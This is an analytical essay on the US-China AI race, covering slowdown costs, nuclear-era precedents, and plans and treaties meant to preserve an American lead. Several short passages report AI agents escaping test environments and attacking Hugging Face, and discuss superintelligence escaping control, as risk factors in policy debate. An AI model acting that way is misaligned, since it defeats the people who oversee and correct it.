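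### What slowing down costs

In November 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of much milder measures: laws that make large AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that delays and complexity would bring the total nearer 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for future rules on audits and chip tracking. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times larger than China's best, an added cost of 2 percent would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

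If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 2 percent cut causes a delay of only about three days. Alexander also considered the case in which he was wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such burdens. Ten successive increases of 10 percent would multiply the cost of training by 2.6, which amounts to a delay of about four and a half months at the same growth rate.

The formula that converts compute ratios into months can also estimate how many months of its lead the leader would lose by deliberately slowing down. The table assumes the leader gives up part of its research compute and the follower gives up none.

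| Research compute given up | Lead lost if effective compute grows 13-fold a year | Lead lost if it grows 7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3 days | 4 days |
| 10 percent | 15 days | 20 days |
| 25 percent | 1.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 50 percent | 3.2 months | 4.3 months |
| 75 percent | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |

A laboratory that gives up half its research compute therefore loses three to four months, but only once, as long as its remaining compute grows as fast as its rival's. That delay would use up about a quarter of the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress calculates from a 16-to-1 compute ratio, but nearly half of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI observed.

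In return, the laboratory gets more time at each level of capability. On Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on compute, a laboratory with half the compute works about 70 percent as fast, so a year's progress takes 17 months. The laboratory gains five months and loses about three months of its lead. Two years' progress would take ten extra months, but the lead would still shrink by about three months if methods continued to spread between the two countries. The laboratory could also use the freed chips for safety research.

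Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its real advantage is its compute, not its few months' lead in research. With 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a leading American laboratory could match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with 29 percent of its chips. Or it could use 57 percent of its chips to put twice as much compute into research as the Chinese laboratory, and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack expects the American laboratory's lead to grow even in the second case.

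That last claim holds only if American methods don't leak. If copying closes 7 percent of the gap each month, the lead of a laboratory using 57 percent of its compute would fall from seven months to between four and five.

Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might lose no time overall, because recklessness causes delays of its own. OpenAI had to pause training after its agents escaped from test environments, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of its agents' misbehaviour. The argument is plausible for OpenAI, but a company that rarely had such accidents would avoid much less delay by slowing down, so it would lose nearly all the time that the slower pace added.

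### When the follower has less to copy

A follower that depends on the leader's work also slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese companies were six to seven months behind the leader with the help of distillation and other borrowing, and would have been 13 to 14 months behind without it.

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. In one, the government limits what laboratories can use, such as compute or AI for research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. That matches the table above for cuts of up to about half.

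A leader that is seven months ahead might be able to stop completely for more than seven months before losing its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. However, Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of copying to fit it, so the model is not independent evidence for that figure.

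Parrack's research speeds lead to a similar estimate. If the follower's own research runs at 1/1.9 of the leader's former speed, and copying closes 7 percent of the gap each month, a follower seven months behind takes nine to ten months to catch up. Both estimates depend on the follower having less compute than the leader. In Gan's model, a follower with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back longer before release. If distillation and similar help save Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh material. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably stay the same and might widen.

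The gap that customers see could shrink at the same time, because new Chinese models would compete with older American ones. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue from delays, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

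Delayed releases wouldn't slow AI research, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and could make it more dangerous, since a company could use a hidden model to build the next one before anyone outside had examined the first. Fudenberg and Koh's result also suggests that a long gap between finishing a model and releasing it makes it harder for rivals to trust each other to slow down. The secrecy that protects the American lead from copying would therefore also hinder an agreement to slow down.

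The benefits of delaying releases and defending against distillation also overlap, because both deny Chinese companies material to copy. If American defences work, those companies will already have lost much of that material. The American lead should then be larger to start with, but a slowdown would do less to hold Chinese companies back, because more of their progress would be their own.

### What could go wrong during a slowdown

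Export controls might fail while the leader is holding back. Mint quotes a Chinese consultant who thinks middlemen could lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, and notes that Beijing could start letting in the H200 chips stored in Hong Kong. By the formula, those chips would shorten the United States' lead by about a month.

A change of policy in Washington could do far more damage. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection that selling advanced chips freely to China would cut the American advantage in new compute from at least ten to one to about two to one. If the advantage in total chips eventually fell to the same ratio, the lead would shrink by seven or eight months. That alone would erase a seven-month lead, and a leader that had already used three months of it on caution would fall behind. The policy could change quickly, as it did for Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

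Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute. A leading American company might still have two to three times as much compute as a project with two thirds of China's chips. If the company gave up half its research compute, the ratio would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5, giving a lead of two weeks to two months. American companies could respond by working together, but Amodei says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

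Despite these dangers, a slowdown can still be wise, especially if the leader can reverse it. A laboratory that moves half its chips from research to safety work or serving customers can move them back within weeks, but one that cancels a data centre may need years to recover. The leader would also need to find out quickly if China pooled its chips or found a new supply.

Slowing down at the wrong time could even increase the danger to the world. In Gan's model, the follower races, and it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the leader caps its monthly risk, it is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but the global chance of one rises. The cap slows the leader mainly towards the end, when models are most dangerous, so the less careful follower catches up when its models are already highly capable. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids much of this. The result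 is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's proposal to save up a lead and use it once AI-run research is under way. But it depends on the follower being less careful, and nobody knows whether a Chinese laboratory close to superintelligence would be.

### How large a lead is enough

People in Washington told Qian, the GovAI researcher, that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could be comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. Amodei's essay says only that the lead should be as large as possible.

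David Sacks took the opposite view of the same uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. But someone could also say that every month counts with a two-year lead. Qian thinks anxiety explains this urgency better than evidence does. People who fear losing to China move from one supposed Chinese advantage to another, such as electricity or data, so no measured lead reassures them.

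How much of its lead the United States can spend depends on what the lead is for. If the aim is to stay ahead, it can spend all but a margin for error. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ran from three to about ten months. A government that trusted the seven-month average and stopped work for six months might find that it had been only four months ahead, though China would need somewhat longer than four months to catch up. If the aim is to disarm China or win a war as easily as the coalition won the Gulf War, a seven-month lead is already too short, so the United States wouldn't lose that ability by spending some of it.

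Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, which is hard to get. To make a year's progress take 11 months longer, a leading American laboratory would have to cut its research compute to 29 percent, the level at which it only matches its Chinese counterpart. By the formula, this would shorten the lead by about six months. The United States could therefore gain roughly the low end of Amodei's range by itself, but only by giving up most of its lead. A second year would require a much larger lead or a Chinese slowdown. If AI tripled the speed of research, the same sacrifice would gain less than four months, although AI might speed up safety research too.

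How much of the American lead to spend also depends on the risk of catastrophe, so people who agree about the size of the lead can still disagree sharply about how much to spend. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and about a year of delay under strict safety rules reduces this to 40 percent. Someone who thought a Chinese victory would be just as bad as catastrophe should accept that delay unless it made such a victory at least 35 percentage points more likely. But if the risk at full speed is only 5 percent, the same proportional reduction brings it to about 2.7 percent, which would justify at most a 2.3-point increase in the chance of a Chinese victory.

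### Too weak or too convenient

Some critics think Amodei's plan would hardly slow anything down. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that audits and tests would constrain a company determined to evade them. Even well-meaning laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

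Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a stronger demand from the AI Futures Project, which wants the United States and China to pause jointly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the group has also proposed capping each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, for example at 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at that limit for two years would still have a 21 percent chance of causing one.

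Others aren't convinced that pacing is worth it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that the risks justify preparation but worry that badly designed rules would do more harm than good, or concentrate power in a few companies. They would first specify what level of automated research is dangerous. If companies exceeded that level, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. In the meantime, they want the United States to extend its lead to gain time and negotiating leverage.

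Many critics think the proposal is self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was leading the field and preparing to go public. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to keep Anthropic ahead. Karpf agrees that competition is pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

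Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the training run's original start date and will not see the new one. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, a month before Amodei presented it as an act of caution. The 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

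Companies have at least as much to gain from the opposite argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used the Chinese threat to fend off regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. In 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale AI was seeking military work at the time.

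Both sides have a motive to persuade, so outside checks are more reliable than either side's assurances. METR already has access to Anthropic's internal data. It could ask for the original training schedule and check whether the run started six weeks late.

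## Plans for making a temporary lead last, and whether preeminence is the right aim

A lead used for safety research still runs out. To be secure afterwards, the United States would need an arrangement that holds once China has caught up. The United States was in a similar position after 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb.

### The atomic monopoly and its aftermath

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the American monopoly to last up to 20 years, and in 1948 the CIA thought it would probably end in mid-1953. Neither knew how much Soviet spies had learned. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed on detailed designs from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians generally think espionage saved the Soviet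 Union a year or two, but it couldn't save much more because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium.

Fuchs's designs were like algorithmic secrets, and uranium was like chips. But a thief who copies a model's weights gets more than Fuchs could offer, because the weights are the finished product.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted everyone to ban and destroy the weapons first. Under Baruch's plan the Americans would have kept their monopoly throughout the transition and their knowledge afterwards. A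 UN commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet bomb project had been running since 1943, so Stalin might have refused any terms.

Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the nuclear monopoly ended, or soon afterwards. Truman's government refused, partly on moral grounds and partly because it doubted an attack would work. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. In 1949 a secret military review concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. This is good evidence that the monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage.

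Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, takes his model from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. He says American power backed this bargain, and he calls the bargain the only path shown to work. It has worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do.

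But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty together, submitting identical drafts in 1967, 18 years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The treaty shows that two rivals can cooperate to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's argument needs evidence that a leader can dictate terms to its main rival, which the treaty doesn't provide.

The United States remained the stronger power for 40 years after losing its nuclear monopoly, because it had richer allies and an economy more than twice the size of the Soviet one. China is a much stronger economic rival than the Soviet Union was, so the United States can't count on the same advantage.

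The comparison with the atomic bomb is weakest on what happens when the follower catches up. A crude Soviet bomb could destroy a city, which was enough to make the Americans careful, however many better bombs they had. Nobody knows whether a Chinese superintelligence a year behind an American one would deter the United States in the same way. AI is also harder for inspectors to track than uranium, which they can weigh, because anyone can copy a file. There is also much less time to negotiate. The talks on the Baruch Plan lasted six and a half months, nearly as long as the whole American lead in AI.

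### Three plans that rely on a lead

| Plan | Lead it needs | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2028 programme | 12 to 24 months | Nothing, except fail to catch up |
| Amodei's entente | Clear military superiority | Eventually stop competing |
| Aschenbrenner's coalition | About two years | Accept terms once it knows it has lost |
| Verified agreement | None, if inspections work | Accept limits and inspectors |
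| Joint project | None | Give up its separate frontier projects |

Anthropic's programme, published in May 2026, requires the least of China. The United States would close the gaps in its chip controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad. In the good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a model as far ahead of its time as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself by attracting allies, who enlarge the market for American AI. It also expects the coalition to write the rules and gain leverage over Beijing.

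In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap. Democracies then have no security advantage, even though they invented the technology.

This bad scenario is close to the present, since China was only about seven months behind. If the lead doesn't grow, the plan fails, and Anthropic doesn't describe another. At current growth rates, a 12-month lead looks possible with tight controls, but a 24-month lead does not. The paper also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage. That is more realistic, but it means the United States would have to renew its lead indefinitely.

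Amodei had described a more ambitious plan, an "entente" or alliance of democracies, in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024. As *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes it, the alliance would use "robust military superiority" as the stick and a share in the benefits of powerful AI as the carrot. Countries would receive that share in return for supporting the alliance's strategy to promote democracy. More and more would join, leaving the worst adversaries isolated. The article adds that the same technology would then defeat censorship in authoritarian countries and help to democratise them.

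This makes the offer hard for the Communist Party to accept, since accepting it would help end the Party's rule. Other countries might well accept it, but not if China provides something similar. Chinese companies already give away good models, so with only a short lead, the alliance would be offering a slightly better product with political conditions attached.

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Sharing of this kind can help recipients build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. An alliance could reduce this risk by offering access to its models while keeping the weights, but its partners would then depend on its goodwill.

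They have reason to worry about that. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American atomic research. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An AI alliance would be similarly lopsided, because the United States has most of the chips and all the leading models. But the Dutch and the Taiwanese have more bargaining power than Britain had, as long as nobody else can make their machines and chips.

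Aschenbrenner's coalition would wait until it was clearly going to win before offering China non-interference, so that Beijing would know it had no better option. This offer is easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's entente because it leaves the Party in power. But the promise is hard to believe because nothing would stop a much stronger America from breaking it later, a kind of problem James Fearon described.

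Aschenbrenner's plan also works worst when the lead is short. If China is two months behind, it will never clearly have lost, so the United States will never make its offer. The United States would also have spent years racing and dismissing treaties, and he himself says it would have no margin for safety.

### Agreement and joint projects

Anthropic and Amodei are open to talks with China, but they want the United States to have a lead in AI first. Anthropic says talks are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei's reason, given in an interview with ChinaTalk, is that if the two countries were evenly matched, the economic and military value of AI would make it rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

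The nuclear record suggests the opposite. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no atomic bombs. It agreed to SALT, the first treaty limiting missiles, in 1972, when it had more land-based missiles than the United States. A country that is behind tends to see a freeze as a way of keeping it there. China dismissed Amodei's September 2026 proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, and Soviet newspapers had said much the same about Baruch's. But parity wasn't the only change by 1972, since both sides had also acquired satellites that could count missiles.

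Nothing comparable exists for AI. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to SALT and places at the edge of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). But from outside, a data centre that is training its successor looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided this kind of problem by banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, while allowing tests underground.

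An AI treaty could likewise limit only what inspectors can see, such as the number of chips in a building. That limit would be cruder than Amodei's. It also wouldn't account for improvements in algorithms, so it would need to fall over time to have the same effect.

Aschenbrenner objects that any such treaty would be unstable, and his reasoning is better than the usual complaint that China cheats. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s left each side with thousands of weapons, so a side that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If both sides had cut to zero, a side that secretly built ten would have gained a great deal. He thinks AI is like the second case, because a few months of secret work could be decisive.

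The faster research moves, the more a party to an agreement can gain by cheating before inspectors notice. If they take two months to notice, the cheat gets two months of progress at today's pace, or 20 months' worth if AI has made research ten times as fast. An agreement would therefore be much easier to keep if it started before AI took over most research. Aschenbrenner's plan is to win first and negotiate afterwards, which leaves any bargaining to the period when a cheat would gain the most.

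The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to the article, Amodei's essay responds to this danger by combining a slowdown with stricter chip controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and a chip shortage doesn't change that belief. By the article's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident data with Beijing.

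This criticism is partly fair. Fewer chips would slow the sprint even if they left the motive for it unchanged. But telling China about cases where American models escaped control would have little downside, and Chinese researchers would probably find it more persuasive than warnings from American executives.

There is some support for starting international cooperation on AI with biological weapons. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is sceptical of most such cooperation but sees a chance here, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for such an agreement "disconnected from reality". There is precedent for Lewis's doubts, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.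 But that treaty required states to give up their own weapons. Governments already want to keep AI models from helping terrorists, so they would have less reason to cheat on an agreement to do that.

Talks on any of this have moved slowly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, trace the first official US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, partly to unofficial talks that began in 2019. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, from the newsletter Sinocism, would have senior officials meet every quarter in a neutral country, with working groups continuing between meetings. It covers nuclear command systems, biological risks and AI accidents, but not the wider competition. Such a dialogue is more realistic than a treaty on the pace of AI, but it wouldn't make anyone's lead last or remove the need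 for one.

Fist and colleagues want a longer lead, technology that lets distrustful countries check each other's AI work, and diplomatic preparation for an agreement. The checking technology is valuable under every plan in the table. Without it, even a victorious coalition couldn't be sure China was keeping to the terms.

A joint international project would go further than a treaty. Both countries would give up separate work at the frontier and build the most advanced systems together, much as the authority Baruch proposed would have run the world's atomic plants. The United States, China and Russia are already building an experimental fusion reactor, ITER, together in France. But the project grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, the members signed the agreement only in 2006, and the reactor is still unfinished. Fusion, unlike advanced AI, also has no immediate military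 value. A joint AI project would have to be on some country's territory, and that country could seize it.

These cooperative plans suffer least from a shorter lead. The United States would have less to bargain with but also less to give up, and a freeze would look less like a trap to China. The danger is that the United States slows down in expectation of an agreement that never comes. It would then have given up some of its lead and gained only time, which is useful only if it does safety work in the meantime.

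### Why many people want democracies to stay ahead

A dictator needs people to carry out orders, and sometimes they refuse. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, though the army found other commanders who would. That October, East German security forces in Leipzig let 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. Machines would remove even this unreliable check. Amodei imagines armed drones following every citizen, and an AI that reads everyone's messages and lists people who disagree with the government, even if they have never said so openly.

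Dictatorships have also tended to soften or collapse when the dictator died, as China's softened after Mao. Aschenbrenner fears that obedient machines could make a regime permanent, along with whatever beliefs its leader held. That would be a much greater loss than a few decades of bad government, because nobody could later correct the mistake.

Some people think a balance of power would be enough to prevent this. Amodei replies that the balance might not last, because recursive self-improvement might give one side a runaway advantage. He adds that even if it did last, each government could still oppress its own people, as the rival empires do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

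The second reply is true, but it doesn't support the plans above as well as Amodei thinks. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with facial recognition and biometric data, long before it had anything like today's models. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages needs only a good model and enough chips to run it, not the best model. An American lead of 12 to 24 months would delay China's strongest tools of repression by about that long. Freeing the Chinese people would take far more power than preeminence provides, and it would break Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

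The argument is stronger for everyone outside China. A democratic coalition that stayed ahead could help Taiwan and others defend themselves and offer governments an alternative to Chinese surveillance systems. That requires enough strength to stop China from dominating other countries, but not enough to dominate China.

### The case against seeking preeminence

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another, which then arms itself in response. On this view, talk of beating China helps create the race it describes. Governments have raced before against rivals they wrongly believed were close or ahead. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and continued after Allied investigators found in late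 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Around 1960, American politicians worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States actually had more missiles.

Securing a lead could also make it harder to use that lead for safety work. A government that has told its public for years that national survival depends on being first will find it difficult to announce a six-month safety delay, even if it is two years ahead.

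Supporters of a lead can answer that one country's restraint doesn't always lead its rivals to hold back. Stalin started his bomb project during the war, while he and the Americans were allies. Chinese companies would pursue better models for commercial reasons whatever Washington said. American rhetoric therefore probably didn't create the competition, but it could still turn it from a commercial one into a military one, since Beijing doesn't yet seem to believe that superintelligence will be decisive.

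Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and wants it to keep enough military and economic strength to deter an attack. But he objects that Amodei never explains what kind of lead would allow China to dominate democracies. A lead matters if one side can do something that the other side can't detect, counter or recover from. A better score on a general index doesn't show that kind of lead, since the United States could be ahead in mathematics while China was ahead in robots. By this test, much of the benefit people expect from preeminence would come from having no serious weakness, which is an easier aim.

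The power to dominate others would also be dangerous at home. Amodei ranks the Communist Party as the greatest threat and democracies with advanced AI second. He puts AI companies further down the list, which he admits is awkward for him to say. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders in a democracy too, but AI would let a president do without them. Existing law might also fail to protect citizens. Amodei's example is that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

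Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and might give other branches of government a say over drone armies so that a handful of people couldn't control one alone. Current Affairs objects that the entente would give this power to a particular American government, one that had just invaded another country.

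The nuclear precedent isn't reassuring about safeguards, since in eight decades the United States has never taken away the president's power to order a nuclear strike alone. The country does have courts, elections and several competing AI companies, which together make it much harder for one person to take control than in China. But some plans for a decisive lead would require a single secret government project, which would weaken several of those protections at once. A modest lead spread over several companies threatens American democracy less than a large one controlled by the executive branch.

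These plans all assume that somebody controls the AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If a superintelligence escapes control, it matters little which country built it. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when discussing China.

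Amodei could reply that control depends on how carefully a developer works, and that China would be less careful. Anthropic's evidence is that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the second figure measures misuse by customers and is weak evidence of whether a model would escape. The American record on containing models is also poor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

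Whether to race then depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with losing control. Suppose holding back gives the United States a 60 percent chance of being first, and whoever is first has an 80 percent chance of keeping control. Racing raises the chance of being first to 90 percent but lowers the chance of keeping control to 60 percent. If American success is worth 1, loss of control 0 and Chinese success v, then holding back is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4v) and racing is worth 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1v). Racing is better only if v is below about 0.23.

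On these invented numbers, someone who thinks a permanent Chinese dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction should race, while someone who thinks it would be a quarter as good as an American success should hold back. But if racing cut the chance of keeping control to 50 percent, holding back would be better even for someone who saw no value in a Chinese victory.
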